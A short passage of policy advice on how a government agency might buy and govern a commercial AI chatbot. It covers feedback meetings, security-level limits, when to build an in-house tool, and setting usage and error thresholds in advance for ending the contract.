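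An agency buying a large company's product for 2,000 users could drop Thunderdome, State's formal process for choosing new features, because it would have little influence over the product. A monthly meeting would be enough to collect complaints, which the agency could use to improve its training or decide whether to renew the contract.

This plan may still not work if the agency holds information that needs the High security level. In that case, the agency should buy a product approved for that level or keep the information out of the chatbot. It should consider building its own tool, preferably with another agency that has the same problem, only if neither option gives staff a useful one.

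OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using an AI system. This agency might set a minimum of 400 weekly users after a year and a limit on serious errors. If the chatbot failed to meet either condition, the agency could let the licences expire, which would be much easier than closing a platform it had spent years building.
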